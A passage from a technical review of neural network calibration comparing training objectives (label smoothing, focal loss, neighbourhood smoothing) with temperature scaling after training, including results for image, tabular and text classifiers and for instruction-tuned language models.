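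Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy ones while keeping any gain in accuracy. It made little difference to the cross-entropy networks, where the top logit adds no information about errors once the confidence is known. Xia and colleagues strongly recommend normalisation for selective classification with smoothed networks. The normalised score is not a probability, though, and choosing p requires held-out labels. Getting both a good ranking and calibrated confidences from a smoothed network therefore requires an extra step after training, which self-calibration was meant to avoid.

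### Ranking under other objectives

Other training objectives don't necessarily share this problem. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Focal loss reached an AUROC of 0.750 after recalibration, compared with 0.699 for standard training, so it improved the ranking even though it made the models underconfident. Horowitz and Gal's penalty, which encourages similar predictions for similar inputs, also improved AUROC over cross-entropy in all five of their image settings.

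Hebbalaguppe and colleagues reported a related measure for several objectives. Label smoothing scored lower than cross-entropy in all five settings, for example 92.1% against 94.0% on a version of CIFAR-100 with some rare classes. Focal loss with MDCA was within 0.2 points of cross-entropy in four settings and 1.1 points lower in the fifth. The researchers describe the measure both as the separation of right from wrong predictions and as the separation of classes. Values above 98% for a network with 74% accuracy fit the second description better, so these figures are only indirect evidence about selective classification.

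Their remedy is to learn the representation first and calibrate afterwards. The first stage trains the hidden layers to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. The second freezes those layers and trains only the final layer with a calibration objective. On the same version of CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy with label smoothing from 47.8% to 58.9% and the separation measure from 92.1% to 96.7%, while ECE fell from 9.2% to 8.8%. The first stage alone takes 1,000 passes over the data, so much of the gain may come from the longer and different training. The two-stage method did not work well with every objective. With mixup, which trains on blends of two images, ECE rose from 6.1% to 18.8%.

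An engineer can also test whether a model's ranking could be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates ranking error from the rest of the gap between a selective classifier and an ideal one, which would answer exactly the inputs it is most likely to get right. The test trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each input and compares these predictions with the classifier's own entropy. If the best such model improves on the entropy by A, the ranking error is at most √(2A) at every coverage. An improvement of 0.005 limits the ranking error to 0.10. A large improvement indicates that the classifier ranks some inputs wrongly, and the second model's predictions help to find them.

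## Comparison with recalibration after training

Calibrating through the training objective is clearly useful to an engineer who can't adjust the finished model. Most engineers can adjust it, and they already need labelled validation data to choose ε, β or γ, so they can use the same data to fit a temperature. A fair test of a training objective therefore compares networks after temperature scaling has been applied to all of them. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2021, but chose penalty strengths by ECE on the test data. Horowitz and Gal repeated it in October 2026 with a better selection rule and more methods.

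### Eleven settings before and after temperature scaling

Horowitz and Gal used the eleven combinations of data and network in the table of newer accuracy figures. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with six existing alternatives: label smoothing, its margin-based version, focal loss, MMCE, MDCA and S-AvUC. They did not test the confidence penalty. For every method, they chose the strength and training epoch that gave the lowest NLL on validation data, then fitted the temperature on the same data.

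Choosing the epoch this way already limits overfitting, which left less overconfidence for the other methods to correct. With a ResNet-50, the cross-entropy networks had an ECE of 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 5.9% on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues measured 16.5% on CIFAR-100 in 2017.

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in eight of the eleven settings before temperature scaling, but in only two afterwards. In the four CIFAR settings, scaling reduced the difference in ECE between the best and worst methods from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE of cross-entropy from 5.9% to 1.6% but raised that of label smoothing from 1.4% to 2.5%. Scaling can raise ECE because the fitted temperature minimises NLL, not ECE.

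The next table shows test NLL before and after scaling. It leaves out the two Amazon review datasets, where the methods hardly differed in accuracy. The last column shows results for Horowitz and Gal's own method, explained below.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Margin-based | Focal loss | Neighbourhood smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 / 0.186 | 0.229 / 0.219 | 0.223 / 0.221 | 0.182 / 0.181 | 0.184 / 0.170 |
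| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.197 / 0.158 | 0.184 / 0.183 | 0.179 / 0.171 | 0.157 / 0.157 | 0.175 / 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 / 0.849 | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.861 / 0.856 | 0.846 / 0.845 | 0.803 / 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.879 / 0.807 | 0.839 / 0.837 | 0.821 / 0.817 | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.776 / 0.761 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 / 1.442 | 1.482 / 1.456 | 1.429 / 1.421 | 1.496 / 1.495 | 1.413 / 1.410 |
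| Helena (table) | 2.565 / 2.562 | 2.550 / 2.550 | 2.550 / 2.550 | 2.591 / 2.591 | 2.553 / 2.550 |
| Jannis (table) | 0.713 / 0.712 | 0.717 / 0.716 | 0.713 / 0.712 | 0.796 / 0.758 | 0.707 / 0.704 |
| Covertype (table) | 0.252 / 0.248 | 0.277 / 0.259 | 0.249 / 0.249 | 0.365 / 0.293 | 0.250 / 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 / 0.731 | 0.641 / 0.636 | 0.631 / 0.632 | 0.785 / 0.707 | 0.802 / 0.729 |

Label smoothing had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in four of these nine settings before scaling and in two afterwards. The margin-based version had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in seven settings before scaling and in three afterwards. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy both before and after scaling. On 20 Newsgroups, it was much better both before and after scaling, which closed less than half of the gap.

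Focal loss kept its advantage in five settings, all on CIFAR or 20 Newsgroups. Its ECE was about 14% on two of the tabular datasets, Jannis and Covertype. Temperature scaling reduced this to 5.6% and 2.9%, respectively, but the NLL was still the worst of any method. Among the penalties that measure calibration error, S-AvUC beat cross-entropy after scaling in six of the nine settings, MMCE did so in four, and MDCA did so in three, mostly by small amounts. Horowitz and Gal combined MDCA only with cross-entropy, not with focal loss, where it had worked best.

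The gain on 20 Newsgroups has little to do with calibration. After scaling, label smoothing had a slightly higher ECE than cross-entropy (2.7% against 2.1%), but it was 6.3 points more accurate. Explaining how a method can lower the NLL without improving calibration requires dividing the loss into two parts.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, start from a known decomposition of proper losses. Take all the inputs that receive the same prediction p, and let q be the actual class frequencies among them. By the identity in the first section, the average cross-entropy on these inputs is H(q) + KL(q‖p). Averaging over all the predictions gives

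expected loss = average KL(q‖p) + average H(q)

The first part is the calibration error, which is zero when every prediction matches the outcome frequencies. The second is the refinement error, which is low when inputs that receive the same prediction mostly belong to one class.

Recalibration replaces each prediction p with some g(p). The best possible g returns the frequencies q, which makes the first part zero and leaves only H(q). It follows that

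refinement error = the lowest loss that any recalibration can reach

calibration error = the current loss − the refinement error

Berta and colleagues proved this for every proper loss and any number of classes. The result also gives a way to estimate both parts without bins, by fitting a recalibration method and comparing the loss before and after.

The three models from the discussion of ranking illustrate the division. Each classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly. The loss here is the cross-entropy between confidence and correctness.

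| Model | Confidences | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all inputs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 on 60 inputs, 0.575 on 40 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.99 on the 80 right, 0.97 on the 20 wrong | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Model C has the highest loss, but a recalibration that mapped confidences of 0.99 to 1 and 0.97 to 0 would remove all of it and make C the best model. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it moves both confidences in the same direction. No recalibration can improve models A and B.

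If an engineer will recalibrate anyway, a training objective helps only by lowering the refinement error or by removing calibration error that the recalibration method would miss. Label smoothing lowered the refinement error on 20 Newsgroups. For the other settings, the evidence depends on the measure. When Horowitz and Gal estimated refinement from the Brier score of the top class, label smoothing beat cross-entropy in eight of eleven settings, but its NLL after scaling was usually worse.

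One likely reason is that NLL also depends on how a network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, and smoothing erases much of that detail. Another is that a single temperature leaves some of a smoothed network's calibration error in place. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet trained with label smoothing had an ECE of 1.2% after temperature scaling and 0.6% after LoRe, a recalibration method that estimates accuracy among similar inputs. The 0.6% was the lowest ECE of any method in that setting.

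### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Engineers commonly stop training at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of that loss while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that each part reached its minimum at a different epoch. The epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither part.

They describe overfitting as a typical cause, because it makes the network overconfident on new data, which raises the calibration error. Meanwhile, the hidden layers may still be learning to separate the classes, which lowers the refinement error. The total loss can rise even though the network is becoming more useful.

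Their remedy is to fit a temperature after every epoch, keep the network with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and use its fitted temperature to correct its calibration. In the CIFAR-10 example, this rule picks a later epoch, where the unscaled loss is higher but the scaled loss is lower. Fitting so many temperatures is practical because the cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so bisection finds the minimum quickly.

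Berta and colleagues tested the rule on two image networks, each trained ten times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Temperature scaling alone clearly lowered the test loss of networks stopped in the usual way, and the new rule lowered it further. Stopping at the best validation accuracy worked less consistently. They also tested boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. The rule helped in most cases on the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller or easier datasets were noisier.

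A simplified model shows why one temperature can be enough. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The error rate and the refinement error depend only on a number a, which measures how well the direction of the classifier's weights matches the best direction. Confidence depends on the size of the weights, s, measured on the same scale. The classifier is calibrated exactly when s = a. If a = 2, the error rate is 16%, and a classifier with s = 4 is overconfident. Dividing its logits by 2 removes all of its calibration error without changing its refinement error.

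Nothing in training forces s to equal a. For logistic regression with many input features and a penalty on large weights, Berta and colleagues proved that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalty strengths. A strength that gives good calibration straight after training can therefore give worse refinement than another strength followed by temperature scaling.

These results concern the stopping point and the weight penalty, not label smoothing or focal loss. But they suggest choosing ε, β or γ by comparing validation NLL after fitting a temperature to each candidate. Horowitz and Gal compared NLL before fitting a temperature, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage in the temperature-scaled results.

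### Neighbourhood smoothing

The method that Horowitz and Gal propose, NeSCal, tries to reduce errors that a single temperature can't. It encourages a network to give similar predictions to similar inputs. Training starts with ordinary cross-entropy. At a chosen epoch, the method connects each training example to the ten others whose last hidden vectors are closest in direction. These connections stay fixed, and the loss becomes

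L = CE(q, p) + λ × average JS(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where the average is over connected pairs. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their midpoint m = (pᵢ + pⱼ)/2:

JS(pᵢ, pⱼ) = ½ KL(pᵢ‖m) + ½ KL(pⱼ‖m)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for equal predictions to 1 for predictions that give no class positive probability in both. For the two-class predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.09. The strength λ falls gradually to zero by the end of training.

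The penalty doesn't use the labels, so it can't tell which of two neighbours has the better prediction. It can still improve calibration on average. Suppose the network predicts the same class for two photographs, with confidences c₁ and c₂, and the true chances that it is right are a₁ and a₂. The errors are e₁ = c₁ − a₁ and e₂ = c₂ − a₂. The sum of their squares is

½(e₁ + e₂)² + ½(e₁ − e₂)²

If both photographs get the average confidence instead, the sum of the errors stays the same, but their difference becomes a₂ − a₁. Averaging therefore helps when

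(a₁ − a₂)² < (e₁ − e₂)²

Neighbourhood smoothing can remove errors that differ between neighbours. If two neighbours both have a true chance of 0.80 and their confidences are 0.95 and 0.65, averaging removes both errors. If the confidences are 0.95 and 0.91, averaging gives 0.93 for both, and nearly all the overconfidence remains. Temperature scaling can remove this shared overconfidence, so the two methods should work well together.

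The results mostly support this reasoning. Neighbourhood smoothing lowered NLL relative to cross-entropy in all eleven settings, both with and without temperature scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest NLL in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. With a ResNet-50, its NLL after scaling was 6.3% lower than the next best method's on CIFAR-10 and 6.0% lower on CIFAR-100. Accuracy also rose in nine of the eleven settings, so better calibration can explain only part of the improvement in NLL.

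A control experiment confirmed that the choice of neighbours matters. Horowitz and Gal connected each CIFAR-100 example to random examples instead of its neighbours. At the same λ, the unscaled NLL was 1.039, compared with 0.803 with real neighbours and 0.878 with cross-entropy. When they reduced λ so that the penalty started at a comparable size, the random connections made almost no difference.

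Before scaling, the penalty reduced NLL by 9% to 12% in the CIFAR settings and 4% on Tiny-ImageNet, but by no more than 1.3% on tabular and text data. In several of the tabular and text settings, neighbouring examples already had nearly equal predictions, so there was little to smooth. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network predicted the same class for only 54% of the connected pairs when the penalty began, so the penalty probably also suppressed some real differences.

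Neighbourhood smoothing is also not a good choice for calibration if the model won't be recalibrated after training. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 trained with it had an ECE of 2.3% before scaling, compared with 1.1% for focal loss and 0.8% for MMCE. When Horowitz and Gal selected its settings by ECE instead of NLL, its ECE on CIFAR-100 fell from 4.0% to 2.5%, but its NLL rose from 0.803 to 0.871. When the training data contained wrong labels, it improved ECE over cross-entropy in all four tests but improved NLL in only one.

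The comparison may somewhat favour neighbourhood smoothing. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Horowitz and Gal searched 30 combinations of λ and starting epoch for neighbourhood smoothing, but no more than two values of ε for label smoothing. None of the three automatic rules they tried for choosing the starting epoch worked across datasets, so the search adds to the computation the method needs. Apart from the search, training took less than 1% longer on CIFAR, and predictions take no extra time.

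They also tried four recalibration methods besides temperature scaling. When they paired each training method with whichever of the five gave it the lowest test NLL, neighbourhood smoothing came first in six of eleven settings. Label smoothing came first on Helena and the five-class Amazon reviews, its margin-based version on 20 Newsgroups, and MMCE on the two-class reviews. Choosing the pairings on test data makes these results optimistic, but they show that even after recalibration, the best training objective depends on the task.

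### The cost of holding data back

With temperature scaling, the network can't train on the examples used to fit the temperature, and these comparisons don't measure that disadvantage. Horowitz and Gal held back 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images for every method. This is fair if every method needs validation data, but an engineer who already knew a good ε for label smoothing could train on all 50,000.

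In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches so that the held-out data can also be used for training. Their networks have a limit, L, on how fast the logits can change as the input changes. After each epoch, they fit a temperature T on held-out data and divide L by it. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident, which tightens the limit, and below 1 if it is underconfident, which loosens it. The process settles where T is 1 and the network needs no correction. They then fix L and continue training with the held-out examples included.

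One of their experiments also shows that rescaling a finished network is not equivalent to training one under a different constraint. A network trained with L = 1 was best calibrated when they multiplied its logits by about 1.85, but among networks trained with different limits, the best calibrated had an L of about 32. The looser limit changed what that network learned, and the network was also much more accurate.

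### Test data that differ from the training data

When new inputs differ from the held-out data used to fit the temperature, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, so the fitted temperature is too low. An objective that makes a network underconfident on familiar data may then have an advantage.

Horowitz and Gal tested their image networks on photographs with corruptions such as added noise or blur. The table gives ECE averaged over all types and levels of corruption.

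| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Neighbourhood smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 17.4% | 14.4% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 25.5% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 15.2% | 13.9% | 17.2% |

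Label smoothing and focal loss improved on cross-entropy in every row. The first row reverses the result on clean photographs, where label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy (4.0% against 2.5%). However, no method was well calibrated on the corrupted images.

Artificial corruptions only roughly approximate real changes in data. Roschewitz and colleagues studied eight image tasks with more natural shifts, such as X-rays from a different hospital system, mammograms from other scanners, tissue samples with different staining, and drawings instead of photographs. They trained six kinds of network from scratch with five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, the confidence penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with the confidence penalty. They then applied several recalibration methods to each network.

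Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with the confidence penalty gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks with shifted data and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks where the test images showed different subtypes of each class, such as other breeds of dog, the combination's ECE was about half that of cross-entropy.

Recalibration removed this advantage. Afterwards, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and for nearly all recalibration methods the differences between losses were not statistically significant. The choice of recalibration data had a larger effect. Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results on shifted data when the held-out set also included images unrelated to the task. They added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary images and gave each photograph a uniform label, with equal probability for every class. The loss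 on these photographs is lowest when the predicted probabilities are equal, so including them raises the fitted temperature.

Temperature scaling with these extra images was the most consistent method across tasks, and it did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. However, networks trained with both penalties but not recalibrated were statistically indistinguishable from networks recalibrated with the texture images, so an engineer without held-out data could get similar robustness from the training loss alone.

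Both approaches often made calibration worse on data like the training set. To see why, suppose a network has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on familiar images, but 70% accuracy and 85% confidence on shifted ones. Lowering every confidence by ten percentage points reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy on the shifted images from 15 points to 5, but creates a 10-point gap on the familiar ones. How much to lower confidence depends on the size of the shift, which the engineer usually doesn't know in advance.

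The pattern was similar for networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models. The combined penalty gave the best unrecalibrated results under shift on six of the eight tasks, and recalibration with texture images still helped. Fine-tuned networks were also substantially better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from scratch, even those recalibrated with a method designed for such data.

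Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of groups of three networks, which improved calibration under shift with every strategy. For these groups, ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging worked best, and the texture images often made calibration worse. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so the texture images may have lowered it too much. They advise skipping the training penalties if recalibration is possible, and using label smoothing and the confidence penalty together if it isn't.

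## Label smoothing in language models

Like the translation systems described earlier, a language model is a classifier that picks one token at a time. The input is the text so far and the label is the next token, so the formula for label smoothing applies unchanged. The vocabulary has from about 30,000 to more than 250,000 tokens, whereas the other classifiers described so far had at most 1,000 classes.

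### Spreading ε over 100,000 tokens

With a vocabulary of K = 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the smoothed target is 0.900001 for the labelled token and 0.000001 for every other token. The loss is lowest when the labelled token's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(1 + 900,000) = 13.7, compared with 4.5 for 10 classes.

Label smoothing with a weight of 0.1 sets a target that gives each wrong token almost no probability but gives all of them together about a tenth. If a model matched this target and sampled each token from its probabilities, about one token in ten would be arbitrary, and only 12% of 20-token answers would contain no such token (0.9²⁰). Always picking the most likely token avoids the problem.

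The smoothed target also gives a synonym of the labelled word no more probability than a fragment of computer code. The same flaw worsened the NLL of the 2019 translation models.

### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

A language model is calibrated on tokens if the tokens to which it gives probability 0.7 come next 70% of the time. In a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, this is the same as being calibrated on whether an answer is right. In an open-ended test, token probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability of the answer is divided among these wordings, so the probability of any one of them is not the model's confidence in the answer.

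Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. Base models, which have only been pretrained on ordinary text, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

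Their explanation builds on the condition of Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its responses agree. Making those responses less likely would lower the cross-entropy, so training should produce this adjustment if it is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer requires a long calculation, and base models were miscalibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step. The theory assumes a proper loss, so it doesn't cover label smoothing.

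Adjusting token probabilities can still improve the calibration of answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* finds that fitting a single temperature to the token probabilities consistently improves calibration over the meanings of answers.

### Instruction tuning with and without smoothing

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, fine-tuning it on example requests and good responses, usually with cross-entropy. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) began *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* by comparing released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. The tuned versions were overconfident, whichever instruction data their developers had used.

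They then fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, once with ordinary labels and once with ε = 0.1. Besides MMLU, they tested the models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Each cell gives the result with ordinary labels and then with smoothing.

| Model | Instruction data | MMLU ECE | MMLU accuracy | HellaSwag ECE | ARC-Easy ECE |
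|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 13.4% / 9.4% | 57.9% / 59.0% | 12.7% / 8.7% | 9.9% / 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 9.6% / 2.8% | 60.0% / 60.3% | 4.4% / 2.1% | 7.8% / 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 7.1% / 1.4% | 60.2% / 60.2% | 4.1% / 2.1% | 6.6% / 3.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Alpaca | 11.3% / 7.3% | 63.8% / 63.6% | 16.2% / 8.7% | 7.0% / 3.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Tulu3 | 5.0% / 1.2% | 65.1% / 64.6% | 4.9% / 2.5% | 5.8% / 3.5% |
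| LLaMA3-8B | OpenHermes | 3.8% / 1.6% | 65.4% / 64.6% | 6.3% / 3.8% | 6.5% / 4.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 34.3% / 12.5% | 52.8% / 53.2% | 12.7% / 8.7% | 13.1% / 6.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 34.1% / 2.0% | 53.3% / 53.1% | 8.2% / 4.1% | 8.6% / 2.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 35.3% / 1.6% | 54.1% / 54.2% | 12.5% / 7.7% | 13.1% / 3.8% |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than one point. The HellaSwag figures for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B on Alpaca are identical, including accuracy, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

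The smoothed target alone can't explain these gains. To get a confidence on a multiple-choice test, researchers typically rescale the probabilities of the answer letters so that they sum to 1. With K = 100,000, a model that matched the smoothed target would give the right letter a probability of 0.900001 and the other three 0.000001 each, so its confidence after rescaling would be 0.999997. Smoothing more likely helps because it limits the growth of all the logits during fine-tuning, including those of the answer letters.

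Huang and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which smoothing keeps a model's internal features more diverse. Fine-tuning tends to reduce this diversity, and a bound from earlier work links low diversity to poor calibration on unfamiliar data. However, the bound assumes a model whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and language models work very differently.

These results all come from fine-tuning pretrained models. A pretrained model has already learned most of its features and is often well calibrated, so smoothing only has to keep a short training run from making its calibration worse. A classifier trained from scratch starts with neither advantage, so findings from one setting may not hold in the other.

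The table also leaves out temperature scaling, which might have done as well.

### Vocabulary size and hidden size

Among LLaMA3 models fine-tuned on the same data, label smoothing clearly improved the one with 8 billion parameters but made little difference to those with 3 billion and 1 billion. It also changed Gemma-2B less than it changed the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has the same hidden size (D, the number of entries in the last hidden vector) but a smaller vocabulary.

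Huang and colleagues explain this with a limit on how confident a model can be. A matrix turns the hidden vector into logits. If no entry of the vector is larger than σ_h, and the matrix can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most σ_C, the length of the logit vector is at most

R = σ_C σ_h √D

For a given length, entropy is lowest when one logit is high and all the others are equal. The gap between them is then almost exactly R, so the highest possible confidence is

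1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−R))

| R | Highest confidence, K = 32,000 | Highest confidence, K = 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.990 | 0.927 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

A smaller hidden size lowers R, and a larger vocabulary lowers the ceiling for a given R. Smoothing can only reduce confidence, so it can't help a model if the ceiling already prevents overconfidence.

The mathematics is sound, but the ceiling matters only if R is below about 15 or 20, and Huang and colleagues do not report R. They also treat σ_C as fixed while the vocabulary size K and hidden size D change, although it depends on both. If the matrix's weight vectors, one per token, have a typical length of 1, σ_C is at least √(K/D), and R is at least σ_h√K. With K = 256,000 and σ_h = 1, R is at least 506, so the ceiling is practically 1. This lower bound on R does not depend on the hidden size, and it rises with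 the vocabulary size.

The ceiling also applies to probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while the tests compare only a few answer letters. With R = 10 and K = 256,000, no token can have a probability above 0.08. But if one letter's logit is 10 above the other three, its probability among the four letters is still 0.9999.

Gemma2-2B contradicts the prediction. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, which replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c) for a constant c. But softcapping never increases a logit's magnitude, so it should lower the maximum confidence a model can reach. A simpler explanation for the pattern among the LLaMA models could be that smaller models fit the fine-tuning data less closely and so become less overconfident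 in the first place.

### Computing the loss without storing the logits

Large vocabularies also create a memory problem. A batch of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 256,000 has 2.1 billion logits, which take up 4,000 MB at two bytes each, before any intermediate results or gradients. Ordinary cross-entropy needs only the labelled token's logit and ln Σ exp(zₖ). Existing software therefore computes the logits in small blocks, adds each block to a running total and discards it. The smoothed loss is

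L = −(1 − ε)z_y − (ε/K) Σ zₖ + ln Σ exp(zₖ)

The middle term needs the sum of all the logits, which the most memory-efficient existing program, Cut-Cross-Entropy, did not compute. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on the graphics processor, to add up this sum from the same blocks. For the batch above, they measured the memory and time needed to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients:

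| Implementation | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 105 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 16,000 MB | 62 ms |
| Liger Kernels | 5,349 MB | 155 ms |
| New kernel | 1,164 MB | 73 ms |

Storing the gradients alone takes 1,161 MB, so little more memory can be saved. In a model without softcapping, the average logit equals the dot product of the hidden vector and the average of all the tokens' weight vectors, so a program can compute the extra term without going through the logits.

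### Tests in other languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on two translated MMLU-style tests. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten options. The table gives ECE, first with ordinary labels and then with ε = 0.1.

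| Test and model | Base model | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU, Gemma2-2B | 5.1% | 31.7% / 4.4% | 18.5% / 4.3% |
| GlobalMMLU, Mistral-7B | 4.1% | 5.3% / 4.3% | 6.6% / 4.6% |
| GlobalMMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 7.1% / 3.2% | 7.3% / 3.8% |
| MMLU-ProX, Gemma2-2B | 4.0% | 17.1% / 8.7% | 10.0% / 5.9% |
| MMLU-ProX, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 13.2% / 11.3% | 12.9% / 10.7% |
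| MMLU-ProX, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 15.9% / 15.3% | 16.3% / 14.8% |

On GlobalMMLU, smoothing brought every model back to within 1.5 points of its base version or better. Instruction tuning had raised confidence even in languages missing from the instruction data, such as Yoruba, without improving accuracy there. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence even though it was applied only to the instruction data.

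The gains on MMLU-ProX were smaller, and the two larger models still had an ECE above 10%. Mistral-7B is an exception to the rule that instruction tuning harms calibration, because its base version had the highest ECE of all.

### Results that conflict

Other work also questions whether fine-tuning with cross-entropy causes overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses people's choices between pairs of responses. The DPO version's confidence in the meanings of its answers was badly miscalibrated, while the other two versions were better calibrated. Released assistants have often had such preference training, so cross-entropy can't explain all of their overconfidence.

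Fine-tuning can improve calibration when the test matches the training task. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. Its ECE fell to 0.6%, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.9%.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, studied up to 20 models and found that many instruction-tuned ones put nearly all the probability on one answer letter. The Mistral models were a notable exception. ECE can hide this problem, because a model with the same confidence on every question can still have an ECE of zero. Agreement between sampled answers stayed well calibrated even after long reasoning, which conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' result for maths. The two studies group and score answers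 differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Two further papers replace the uniform target. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that applying a temperature above 1 raises a prediction's entropy by a given amount with the smallest change to the prediction, measured by KL divergence. A synonym therefore stays more likely than a piece of unrelated code. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) take the target from a slowly updated copy of the model that has the correct response in its prompt. With Qwen2.5-3B, their method averaged 70.7% accuracy on four new tasks, compared with 68.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu, An and colleagues attribute the gains to the plausible alternatives in the target, not to smoothing itself.

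The confidence penalty improved next-word prediction on Penn Treebank in 2017, but Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) reversed its sign in *Entropy Regularization*. They added λH(p) to the loss to reward low entropy in tasks where many solutions are correct and the training data contain only one.

Their argument starts from a question with two right answers, each of which the demonstrator gives half the time. A model that gives each of them probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A second model, which has memorised the demonstrated answer, gives that answer probability 0.625, the other right answer 0.125 and a wrong answer 0.25. Its loss is lower, at 0.47, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. It also has higher entropy (0.90 against 0.69), so with the reversed penalty the first model has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 1.1.

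In the experiments, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 49.1% to 58.2% with λ = 8, the largest value tried. On programming tasks, it rose from 52.7% to 57.1% with λ = 1, but most of that gain disappeared at λ = 6. These gains are in accuracy rather than calibration, and a loss that rewards low entropy would probably make an overconfident model even more overconfident.

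## Online and streaming training

Some classifiers keep training for as long as they run. For example, a system that predicts clicks on advertisements may keep learning from new users. Because training doesn't end, post-training recalibration has no natural time to start. This is the main argument for putting calibration into the training objective, though its strength depends on the kind of data stream.

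### Stable and changing streams

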